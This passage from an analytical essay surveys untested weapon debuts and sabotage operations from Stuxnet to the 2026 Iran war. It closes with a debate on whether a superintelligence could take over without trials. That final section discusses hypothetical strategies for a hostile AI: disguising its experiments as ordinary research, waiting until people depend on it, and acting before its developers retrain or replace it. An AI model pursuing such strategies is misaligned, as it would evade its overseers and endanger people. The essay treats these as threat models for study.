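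The output figures support Lindsay, but the value of a delay also depends on the attackers' alternatives. Broad and colleagues reported that Israel had asked Bush for bunker-busting bombs for an air strike that it expected to set Iran back by about three years. Bush refused. If Stuxnet delayed Iran by even one year without starting a war, the two governments may have thought it worthwhile. Langner also points out that officials later boasted about the operation to a reporter, which suggests that they did not consider it a failure.

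Langner disagreed with Lindsay about who could carry out similar attacks in future. He accepted that Stuxnet had needed a government's resources, above all for testing. But he thought later attackers would choose easier targets, such as power stations and factories, and make up for less reliable methods by attacking more sites.

### fast16

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described another sabotage program from the same period. The company had found a copy in 2019 but could not work out what the program did until its researchers used AI. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates the main parts to 2005. The program looked for certain kinds of engineering software and altered the software's calculations as it ran. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so that an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would get the same wrong answer.

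SentinelOne could not identify every target, but it found matches in three programs that engineers used to simulate things like car crashes, buildings and the movement of water. One was LS-DYNA, which researchers in Iran had also used to study explosives. The name fast16 had already appeared in a collection of hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency and published in 2017. It was on a list of programs that the agency's hackers were supposed to leave alone if they found them on a target's computer. This suggests that the United States or an ally wrote fast16, though no government has admitted it.

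A month later, the security company Symantec published *Fast16* (2026), which confirms LS-DYNA as a target, identifies a similar program called AUTODYN as another, and concludes that fast16 interfered only with simulations of nuclear explosions. David Albright, who also led the work on Natanz, told Zero Day that Iran was the likely target, though he couldn't rule out North Korea or Syria.

SentinelOne describes fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, counting from Stuxnet's discovery. Zero Day calls them contemporaries, because Stuxnet's makers were registering internet addresses for it in November 2005, three months after the surviving copy of fast16 was finished.

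fast16 must have been far easier to test than Stuxnet. LS-DYNA was a commercial product, and anyone with a copy could check on an ordinary computer that the sabotage worked. But the attackers still had to know which version their victims used. Symantec found code for up to ten versions and thinks the attackers kept up with their targets' software over several years. They apparently added one older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had noticed something odd and gone back to software they trusted.

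No outsider knows how well the program worked. Albright thinks engineers would have missed changes of a few percent and wasted months trying to fix a sound design. Symantec is less sure, because the program changed some results but not others that depended on them, and an expert might have noticed the inconsistency.

fast16 attacked the enemy's trials rather than its weapons. Albright believes that by 2005 Iran had cut back its weapons program and was relying on computer simulation instead of physical tests. Simulation hides work from satellites and inspectors, but it also means trusting the computer. A single honest experiment, or a calculation on a machine that had never been connected to the others, could have exposed the fraud.

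### Attackers with less preparation

In 2007 American engineers showed that computer commands alone could wreck a large diesel generator, and CNN broadcast film of the test. The first blackout caused by hacking came on December 23, 2015, when hackers, probably Russian, cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for months, and they manually operated the companies' own control systems to switch off substations while the staff watched. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours.

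A year later the same group, known as Sandworm, tried to automate the work. Western governments identify Sandworm as a unit of Russian military intelligence. On December 17, 2016, its program Industroyer shut down a substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city for just over an hour.

Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the blackout was meant to be a first step toward destroying equipment. Industroyer also wiped control computers and tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a power line before a fault can damage the equipment. Slowik thinks the attackers expected Ukrainian engineers to rush to restore power by hand, without working screens or relays, and wreck the equipment in the process. But a programming mistake sent the commands for the relays to the wrong addresses, and the relays kept working.

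Industroyer might not have destroyed anything even without the mistake, because substations have other protection. Still, the attackers could have bought the same relay and found the error in an afternoon. Like the US Navy with its torpedo, they skipped a cheap test that the enemy could not have seen.

The attackers behind the Triton malware seem to have tested it inside the target. In 2017 they broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous, so disabling it could allow an explosion or a release of poisonous gas. The plant shut down in June, and engineers blamed a mechanical fault. After it shut down again in August, investigators found the malware.

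FireEye, the security company that investigated, thought the attackers had probably tripped the plant by accident while still developing a way to cause physical damage. The safety controllers had detected a mismatch among themselves and shut everything down, as designed. The attackers reportedly had access to the plant operator's network from 2014, and may have bought a controller to practice on. If so, it did not prepare them for how the controllers would behave in a working plant. They escaped detection after one failure, much as the German army did when its gas shells froze at Bolimów, but the next failure exposed the attack.

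Sandworm attacked the Ukrainian grid again in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Its new program, Industroyer2, was simpler than the one from 2016 and had no component for attacking relays. The hackers set it to cut the power on the evening of April 8. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the Slovak security company ESET found it and, according to Ukrainian officials, prevented a blackout that could have affected two million people. According to a leaked government document, nine substations were temporarily switched off, but an official said this early report was mistaken.

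ESET had analyzed the 2016 program and could recognize its successor. Russia's earlier attacks had therefore served as trials that revealed its methods to defenders, and they had given Ukrainian engineers years of practice at running the grid by hand.

That October, Sandworm did cause a power cut, on the same day as a wave of Russian missile strikes. The security company Mandiant found that the hackers had controlled the equipment by sending commands through software the utility already used, rather than through a specially built program. They may have needed only about two months to prepare that part of the attack. Nobody has published the size of the blackout, so it is hard to compare with the others.

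On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They ruined some of the farms' control equipment, and the farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase the computers, and the heat stayed on. Poland's computer emergency team linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service, while the security company ESET thought Sandworm was responsible.

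The attackers in Poland had broken into many sites, as Langner expected, but more targets help only if an attack does something useful at each one. The attackers could break a wind farm's communications equipment without stopping its turbines, so even success at every wind farm might not have cut anyone's power.

### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher in Zurich, offers a general explanation for such disappointments. He compares hacking to the work of undercover agents, who also have to get inside an enemy's organization and use it against its owner. He measures an operation by its speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect. Intensity combines how badly it harms each target with how many targets it reaches. Control is how far the attackers can direct both the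 system and the consequences. He argues that a gain in one of these usually means a loss in the other two.

Secrecy is the main reason. Maschmeyer explained in Lawfare that a victim who discovers the intrusion can often end it fairly easily by removing the malware, closing the security gap and changing the passwords. Hackers who hurry are more likely to make mistakes or give themselves away. If they attack more targets, more people might notice and more systems might behave unexpectedly.

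The table also includes NotPetya, a Sandworm program that spread through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It wiped computers around the world, including some in Russia, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, pressure attack | about two years | uncertain, probably modest | close, and secret for years |
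| Stuxnet, speed attack | unknown | about 1,000 centrifuges | spread to about 100,000 computers |
| Ukraine, 2015 | months | 225,000 customers, up to six hours | good, because people ran it by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | months | part of Kyiv, about an hour | relay component failed |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | about three years | two plant shutdowns | exposed itself by accident |
| NotPetya, 2017 | months | about $10 billion in damage | almost none once released |
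| Ukraine, April 2022 | about two months | little or none | defenders found it |
| Poland, 2025 | months | damaged equipment, no blackout | partly blocked |

As Maschmeyer would predict, no operation in the table was fast, severe and well controlled all at once. Stuxnet is the best evidence for an actual trade-off, because its target stayed the same while its method changed. The attack on rotor speed apparently destroyed more centrifuges than the earlier attack on pressure, but it also spread across the world and exposed the operation. NotPetya is also consistent with a trade-off.

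The Saudi and 2016 Ukrainian attacks fit the theory less well. Both took a long time, yet the attackers achieved neither much effect nor much control. Maschmeyer could reasonably answer that patience makes control possible without guaranteeing it, and that these attackers made mistakes. But then only an operation that was fast, effective and well controlled would count against the theory, and a government that managed one might keep it secret. The table is also short and includes only operations that somebody noticed.

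Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low opinion of cyber operations left out several important factors. A writer in War on the Rocks accepts that US Cyber Command has chosen control and intensity over speed, but blames the command's organization rather than the technology. The command inherited a patient way of working from the National Security Agency, so it takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours. If so, a better organized attacker, perhaps one using AI agents, could become faster without giving up much control. Better testing to fix the relay code would likewise have made the 2016 attack stronger without making it easier to detect.

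In a reply to Healey, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. That would make it harder to follow Axelrod's advice to save a surprise for the highest stakes. The Allies held Window back for a year and a half, and it still worked because German radar had not changed its wavelength. A cyber weapon, however, can stop working after a routine software update, even if the defender does not know the weapon exists.

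## New weapons and surprise strikes, 2022 to 2026

### Russia's plan for Kyiv

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, with a plan kept secret from most of the soldiers who had to carry it out. They were supposed to conquer the country in ten days so that Russia could annex it by August, according to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a study from RUSI, a London defense institute. The study's lead author, Zabrodskyi, was a Ukrainian general, and it relies on Ukrainian General Staff data that outsiders can't check. RUSI describes it as testimony rather than academic research.

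A very small group of officials drew up Russia's plan to invade Ukraine. Even some deputy heads of branches in the General Staff learned of it only days ahead, and most units got their orders about 24 hours before they crossed the border. They set off short of fuel, food and ammunition, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers arrived in towns with unloaded weapons. Some units asked residents where they were, which gave away their position to Ukrainian artillery.

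The secrecy did fool Ukraine. Its intelligence services listened to the Russian troops gathering north of Kyiv, learned that the soldiers did not expect a war, and took this as a sign that the threat to the city was a feint. Ukraine kept about half its mobile forces in the east and began moving others only about seven hours before the invasion. North of Kyiv, the Russians came to outnumber the defenders by 12 to 1. The soldiers' ignorance therefore helped deceive Ukraine, although it also contributed to Russia's failure, and Russia could hardly have briefed them properly without losing some of the surprise.

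But the planners could have asked a few trusted officers to play the Ukrainians. Zabrodskyi and his co-authors found no sign that anyone did. The plan had no fallback, and they think this mattered much more than the Russian security service's bad forecast of how Ukrainians would react. They also think the plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently, since Kherson and Melitopol in the south fell with little fighting. Those captures are fair evidence that speed could work, though Ukraine had left no major units to defend the approach from Crimea.

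The landing at Hostomel airport, 12 miles from the center of Kyiv, was the most important part of the plan. *The Battle of Hostomel Airport* (Collins, Kofman and Spencer, 2023) describes how about 34 helicopters brought in 200 to 300 elite troops to hold the runway for transport planes. About 200 Ukrainian national guardsmen, mostly new conscripts and support staff, had parked trucks on the runway, and they shot down several helicopters. The Russians took the airport by early afternoon, but 18 planes with about 1,000 reinforcements turned back in midair, perhaps because of Ukrainian artillery fire. That night the Ukrainians counterattacked and then cratered the runway, so it was useless when Russian ground troops arrived the next day.

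Russian forces had used similar openings before, including in Prague in 1968 and Crimea in 2014, and the troops at Hostomel regularly practiced helicopter assaults. They could have rehearsed this assault at any large Russian airfield, but Collins and colleagues found no evidence that they knew the plan early enough. They could not have learned from a rehearsal how hard the Ukrainian conscripts would fight. Areh (2026), in *On the Front Lines of Kyiv*, likewise attributes the failure to both Ukrainian resistance and Russian mistakes. Russia could not repeat the surprise, because Ukraine was mobilizing within hours. Russian troops kept attacking the suburbs for a month and then withdrew.

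### A bomb with only safety tests

The ground-launched small diameter bomb (GLSDB) combines two proven parts, a glide bomb that American aircraft had dropped for years and the motor of an old artillery rocket. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab developed it so that troops could hit targets about 90 miles away. The United States approved it for Ukraine in February 2023, and Ukraine was reportedly using it a year later.

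In April 2024 Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that a weapon of this kind had failed in Ukraine. To save time, the Pentagon had asked the maker to test it only for safety. LaPlante joked that "the operational testing will be non-cooperative with the Russians." He did not name the weapon, but The War Zone's *Have Ground Launched Small Diameter Bombs Been 'Thrown Aside' By Ukraine?* points out that the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) is the only weapon known to have gone to Ukraine that fits his description. A month later, *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* (Stone, 2024) cited three people familiar with the problem who said that jamming had kept many GLSDBs from hitting their targets.

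Jamming can explain only part of the failure. LaPlante also blamed tactics and the difficulties of launching from the ground. According to internal Ukrainian assessments cited in The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report*, the same bomb resisted jamming when aircraft dropped it. The ground-launched version flies almost twice as far, so it may spend longer without a satellite signal. Engineers later strengthened the connections inside it, which suggests that the shock of launch was damaging some weapons. A few dozen test shots on an American range would probably have exposed that fault, and Russia would have learned little from them.

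Russian jamming was harder to reproduce because it kept changing. The Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, worked well at first in Ukraine, but its effectiveness fell from 70 percent to 6 percent within months as new jammers appeared, according to expert testimony to Congress quoted in Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024). A full set of tests in 2023 would have measured the GLSDB only against the jamming in use that year.

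The failure wasted some weapons, which cost about $40,000 each, and lost the trust of their users. LaPlante said soldiers fighting for their lives will try a weapon three times and then throw it aside. But the United States could try again. In March 2025 it was preparing to send an improved version after 19 test launches, which The War Zone's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine For Its Second Try* describes. Even if all 19 worked, the zero-failure rule would support a reliability of only 85 percent, against whatever jamming the testers had set up. The result of the second attempt is not publicly known.

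### Attack drones with AI guidance

The HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, is a small drone that flies into its target and explodes. It uses AI to pick out targets, and once a human pilot has confirmed one, it can finish the attack by itself. In early 2026 German media reported that, according to a confidential Ukrainian document, the HX-2 had hit its target in only 5 of 14 cases.

Most of the reported faults had little to do with AI. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* lists unstable video links and a fixed camera without zoom, which forced pilots to fly dangerously close to identify a target. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* reports that only a quarter of the drones took off in another frontline test, and that Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult. The accounts differ on jamming. Militarnyi's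 summary says the causes mostly lay in the drone itself, while Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the link to the pilot.

Helsing (2026) called the coverage misleading. It said that the HX-2 had scored at or near 100 percent in military tests in three countries, that Ukraine had approved it for the front, and that the unit that tested it there had asked for over 1,000 more. Officials and the company also said the poor figures came from an earlier configuration.

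| Setting | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front, 2025 | 5 hits in 14 | Ukrainian document, through German media |
| Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | at or close to 100% | Helsing |
| Exercise in Lithuania with jamming, spring 2026 | 15 of 17 targets | razomua.media |
| Trials in Portugal with satellite navigation jammed, fall 2026 | 100% | Helsing |
| German live-fire trial, November 2026 | passed, number of shots not disclosed | German procurement office |

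The Lithuanian result comes from razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. If the drone had been equally good there and at the front, a gap this wide between the two results would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But Helsing had changed the drone in between, so the gap could reflect better engineering, easier conditions on a training ground, or both.

Reporters from the German broadcaster DW watched a Ukrainian crew use the HX-2 drone near Pokrovsk in March. The motor failed to start at first, and after the drone took off, clouds made navigation so difficult that the crew gave up. On a later flight the crew hit a truck. Helsing told DW that too few of the drones had flown at the front to judge their performance (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). By October an industry source was claiming thousands of missions and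 growing demand, according to Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026). The source did not give a hit rate, which is needed to settle how well the drone performs.

The Jerusalem Post reports that a rival German drone, Stark's Virtus, missed on all four attempts in British and German trials in late 2025, and that one drone's battery caught fire when it crashed. Four misses are too few to rule out a true hit rate as high as about 50 percent. Stark replied that progress comes from testing often and learning quickly. Virtus has since passed its German live-fire trial. *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (hartpunkt, 2026) dates that trial to August 2026, but *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) puts the trials of both Virtus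 and the HX-2 in November. Neither drone has finished qualifying for service.

Two Altius drones made by Anduril crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after diving 8,000 feet, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that these were isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and that failures were a natural and intentional part of testing. That answer is reasonable for a trial, but less so for the Altius, which troops already use. Anduril had sent about 100 of the drones to Ukraine in 2023.

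The American company Shield AI did better with its V-BAT reconnaissance drone, which passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024 after eight months of changes. The company told Fortune (2025) that the V-BAT flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and found over 200 Russian targets. All these makers could tolerate a bad debut because a drone is cheap enough to lose and the enemy learns little from one that crashes on takeoff.

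### The pagers

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in the hands and pockets of members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The next day, many of the group's handheld radios exploded too. The two attacks killed about 40 people and injured more than 3,000. In November, Israel's prime minister acknowledged that his country was responsible.

Two retired officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the preparations to the CBS program *60 Minutes* in December 2024. They said the Mossad had blown up pagers beside dummies to find a charge that would hurt the user but not a person standing nearby. They also said it had tested ringtones to find one urgent enough to make people take the pager out, and had found that people took about seven seconds to answer it.

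The officers had an interest in making the attack sound precise, and the tests with dummies were based on the assumption that the intended target would be holding the pager. One of the dead was a nine-year-old girl who, according to her family, had picked up a beeping pager at home.

The Mossad had arranged the manufacture of the pagers itself, so it could run tests on pagers identical to the ones Hezbollah would carry. Hezbollah then carried them for months, which showed that they worked in daily use, and reportedly put some through airport scanners without finding the explosive. Israel could not know in advance whether thousands of them would go off together, or whether someone would take one apart first. It could not use the same trick again once Hezbollah knew about it, so it set off the rigged radios before Hezbollah had time to collect them.

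Israel was ready to exploit the confusion. Within two weeks it had bombed Hezbollah's missile stores, killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and sent troops into southern Lebanon.

### The raid on Russia's bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins and smuggled into Russia. Truck drivers, who apparently didn't know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The roofs opened, and pilots far away flew the drones using Russian mobile phone networks. The operation took about 18 months to prepare.

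Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters a few days later that the drones had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about ten. Independent analysts using satellite images mostly counted around a dozen destroyed or badly damaged, at two of the five targeted bases. A truck bound for one of the other bases burned on the way. Ukraine's count may include lightly damaged aircraft that look intact from above, but the lower figures are better supported. The raid was a success even by those figures, because Russia no longer builds most of these bombers.

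Ukrainian pilots had already been flying similar drones into Russian vehicles every day for years. The security service reportedly used retired Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum to train software that could guide a drone to a plane's weak points if the signal dropped. But it couldn't rehearse at the real bases or be sure that the phone network would keep working and that nobody would search the trucks. Russia afterward moved bombers farther away and increased its truck searches, so a similar raid would have been much harder.

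### Fordow

Iran's uranium plant at Fordow lay under about 80 to 90 meters of rock. The American GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb designed for deeply buried targets, was first used in combat on June 22, 2025, when B-2 bombers dropped 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz.

Four days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that an officer at a Pentagon agency that studies buried targets had begun working on Fordow in 2009. A colleague later joined him, and they studied the site's geology, its construction and the equipment going in and out. Caine said engineers ran so many simulations for the bomb that they were secretly the biggest users of supercomputer time in the United States. They also tested real bombs there many times, and Iran could learn little about the plan from those tests.

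The crews aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. Iran had capped the shafts with concrete a few days before, so the planners used the first bomb at each shaft to break the cap. The next four were to go down the shaft and explode inside, and the sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. Caine said all the bombs went where the crews intended. The planners could not test the bombs on the real mountain, but they could have come back with more, because Iran's air defenses were already in ruins and Iran could not have moved an underground plant in a week.

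President Trump immediately said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. In a leaked, low-confidence early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The CIA's director said key sites would take years to rebuild, and in July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated a delay of up to two years.

The dispute is partly over two different questions, whether the bomb worked and how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working, since machines so sensitive to vibration could hardly have survived. But more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for, and Iran may have stored it elsewhere. IAEA inspectors had still not returned to Fordow when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran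 again in February 2026. The bomb probably worked on its debut, but the delay to the whole program can still only be guessed at.

### Two American debuts in the war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of that war, US Central Command announced that its forces had used LUCAS in combat for the first time. LUCAS is a cheap one-way attack drone that American engineers developed by copying Iran's Shahed. In March the command confirmed the first combat use of the Precision Strike Missile, a ballistic missile the army fires from trucks.

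Neither weapon depended on secrecy. The Navy had launched a LUCAS from a ship in the Gulf in December 2025 and published pictures of it. The Army had spent years firing the missile on test ranges and had aimed two at a moving ship in the Pacific in 2024. The military had enough of both weapons that poor results on the first day would not have ended their use. Central Command announced no hit rates, so its announcements show that the weapons were ready for combat but not how well they performed.

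### Common features of the successes

The pager attack, the raid on the bombers and the bombing of Fordow all relied on familiar physics. Their planners had between 18 months and 15 years to prepare, and each had either the real target or a good substitute to work with. Israel had the pagers themselves, Ukraine had old Soviet bombers, and the United States had studied one mountain for years and run tests on buried targets at home. The aims were also limited, and none of the attacks had to win a war by itself. Israel wanted to disable Hezbollah's members, Ukraine wanted to destroy some aircraft, and the United States wanted to wreck particular underground halls.

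Russia had also prepared for months, with detailed plans and agents already in Kyiv. But it was trying to take over a country of some 40 million people, and the later steps of its plan depended on the earlier ones succeeding. The successful attacks could have worked despite many separate failures. Hundreds of pagers could have been duds, most of the Ukrainian drones could have missed, and the Americans brought a spare bomb for each shaft.

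Private preparation works best when the enemy has no time to respond during the attack. The GLSDB failed even though it had familiar parts and a limited aim. One difference from the attacks on Hezbollah and Fordow is that Russian operators could jam the GLSDB throughout its flight and had months to get better at it. Hezbollah's members had a few seconds to react, and Fordow's defenders could do nothing once the bombs were falling.

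Even the pager attack came close to failing. Israel reportedly set the pagers off earlier than planned because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives.

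## The argument over whether a superintelligence would need trials

The human planners behind the pager attack and the Fordow raid had a long time to test in private. Some people who worry about AI think a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, could manage with very few or no tests.

### An attack without a rehearsal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described such an attack in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of tasks people can.) In his scenario, an AI with internet access gets unsuspecting people to make proteins for it. These form microscopic machines, which build better ones that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence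 to think of something better.

In this scenario, nobody notices the superintelligence rehearsing. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also argues that a much smarter mind could learn from much less evidence. There is a mathematical limit to how little evidence is enough, because a yes-or-no answer can rule out, on average, at most half of a set of equally likely possibilities. A planner who starts with a million possibilities needs about 20 answers, since 2^20 is just over a million. Human scientists usually need far more because they ask poor questions and miss what the answers imply.

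AlphaZero is weak evidence that a superintelligence could do without trials. The rules of Go define the game completely, so a computer that knows them can simulate it exactly, and AlphaZero played millions of games in such a simulation.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, expanded the argument into a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its chapter "We'd Lose" addresses the objection that even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technology. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict who would win without predicting how, as they can when a beginner plays a chess champion. But the champion has already played thousands of games by the same rules.

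The book's long fictional example is slower than the 2022 scenario. An AI called Sable acts through people for some time, because at first it can't keep its own computers running without them. In this version, much less has to go right on the first attempt.

### Thirty years of human hands

Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, objected that the AI Yudkowsky describes skips the trial and error that human inventors go through. However fast an AI thinks, it has to rely on people for physical work until it has machines of its own. Sokolsky thinks this would limit it to roughly the human pace of invention.

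Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Both teams drew on decades of earlier work. Sokolsky counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced airplanes, 63 from an early submarine to one that sank a warship, and 36 from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine. He predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without people.

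These intervals are a poor measure of how much testing an invention needs. Factories built tens of thousands of airplanes during the First World War, well before Sokolsky's date for mass production. Sokolsky also counts 40 years from Einstein's relativity to Hiroshima, but scientists discovered nuclear fission only in late 1938, less than seven years before the bomb. During much of the other intervals, few people worked on the problem or had money for it. Still, even the hurried bomb project depended on measurements such as Segrè's, which ruled out one of its designs.

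Suppose a project needs 100 rounds of experiments, each with 60 days of thought and 30 days in the laboratory. People would finish in about 25 years. An AI that thought instantly but ran the same experiments would take about eight. If it also learned enough from each result to need only 20 rounds, it would finish in less than two years, but somebody could still notice one of those rounds.

Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need to develop the technologies in dispute. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests estimating this one technology at a time. A researcher would define the technology precisely, state what the AI can do and what equipment it controls, and then estimate the time required. This would be better evidence than an average across technologies such as submarines and vaccines.

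Sokolsky also argues that an AI that wants to survive would have to replace the economy that supports it. Even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, railways and power stations, and computer chips depend on far more. An AI that killed everyone too soon would fail at exploitation, because nobody would be left to keep the electricity on. So Sokolsky expects a hostile AI to cooperate for decades, persuade people to let it run their supply chains, and only then attack. Sokolsky disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about the date, and thinks Yudkowsky's predictions will probably come true in the long run.

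### Reasoning and missing facts

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that however clever the designer is, somebody has to make the molecules and measure what they do. The argument doesn't rely on how long past inventions took. A good engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every chip on it, but nobody has a catalog of well-understood parts for self-copying molecular machines.

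The field also has little earlier work to build on. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal searched for "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for the machines, and found no scientific papers that used it. Researchers have worked on related ideas under other names but have never built anything like the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario.

Titotal explains why knowing the equations that govern ordinary matter, as physicists already do, isn't enough to let an AI replace the laboratory with a simulation. To describe N electrons exactly, with space divided into K points in each direction, a computer needs roughly K^(3N) numbers. For 28 electrons and 10 points, that is 10^84, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

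Physicists therefore use approximations. Titotal compares two methods of predicting a material's band gap, which determines the color of an LED, among other things. The comparison of their running times is based on the assumption that the faster method takes a minute for 100 electrons.

| Electrons | Faster, rougher method | Slower, more accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
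| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Even a careful version of the slower method gets the figure for diamond wrong by 8 percent. An AI could perhaps invent better methods, and nobody has proved that today's are close to the best possible. It could also choose materials for which the rough method works well. Still, the example shows that knowing the laws of physics does not guarantee being able to predict what a new machine will do.

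Other facts can't be calculated at all. Titotal imagines an AI that chats with an employee for a week and then has to guess the employee's password on the first try. A clever guesser would have a good chance if the password were made of common words. But if it is the name a stranger gave the employee's first cat 20 years ago, the chat probably contains nothing that would reveal it, however long the AI thinks about it.

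A first attempt can fail because the planner reasoned badly, because the right calculation needed too much computing, or because the planner lacked a fact. A more intelligent planner makes fewer reasoning errors and may find a calculation that needs less computing. Only observation can supply a missing fact, although someone else may already have made and recorded the observation. It can be hard to tell which of these caused a failure, as the dispute over Castle Bravo shows.

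Yudkowsky replied to the nanobot argument in the comments below it. He wrote that in 2008 people had told him even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold, when he had claimed only that it could do so for proteins chosen to be predictable. Then AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program far short of superintelligence, learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. Its success is a good reason not to declare a calculation impossible. Sokolsky had pointed out in his post that AlphaFold couldn't handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that attach to them, but a version released in 2024 can often handle both.

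But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. It got much more out of those observations than people had, and it could not have worked without them. The nanobot post answered that no such collection exists for a completely new kind of molecular machine.

Another defender of Yudkowsky's view proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers try to design a working nanomachine. They are immortal, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but they have limited computing power and can't run useful experiments. The defender guessed that this team would have about a 40 percent chance of success, and expected a superintelligence to be even more capable. A skeptic, also guessing, thought that the published papers don't contain enough usable detail, because they come from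 different laboratories with different equipment.

### Planning around ignorance

An AI doesn't have to attack with microscopic machines, though. It needs only one good plan, and it can reject any plan that depends on facts it doesn't have. Los Alamos took a similar approach to its uranium bomb, choosing familiar gunnery and using extra uranium. In a reply to the nanobot post, one commenter quotes Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, on how people built bridges before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Drexler writes that engineers avoid the unknown where they can and add a safety margin where they can't.

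This is probably the best reply to the objection, because on this view the attacker can succeed without the missing facts. But a planner can only add a margin for something it knows to be uncertain. The designers of the robot's camera had no reason to allow for yellow circuit boards until they knew some existed. A planner that compares thousands of untested plans and picks the most promising will also tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated. Better judgment makes that error smaller but doesn't remove it.

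An AI could also adjust its plan along the way. Only the stages where a failure would let somebody stop the plan have to work the first time. If an early stage fails and nobody understands why, the AI can try again, as the German army did after its gas failed in the cold at Bolimów. The same commenter suggests that a design could include its own experiments and adjust to the results. The more of a plan that works this way, the less the AI has to predict correctly in advance.

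Some of the experiments might pass as ordinary research. The nanobot post answers that unrelated experiments would teach an AI almost nothing about nanomachines. That seems right, but people may want the related experiments for their own reasons, such as developing medicines. They could then watch the work without seeing a threat, much as Israel watched Egypt's exercises in 1973. The post accepts that this could matter in the long run and suggests closely watching the technologies an AI would most likely need for a takeover.

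Finally, an AI could wait. If people come to rely on AI to run laboratories, factories and armies, an AI will learn much of what it needs to know from its ordinary work, and a takeover will require less new technology. But waiting is risky, because the AI's developers may retrain or replace it, or a rival AI with different goals may act first.

### One critical try on each side

Yudkowsky's best-known argument about trials concerns people rather than AI. He says people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment here means making an AI's goals safe enough that it won't turn on people when it could win. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from one that killed everyone.

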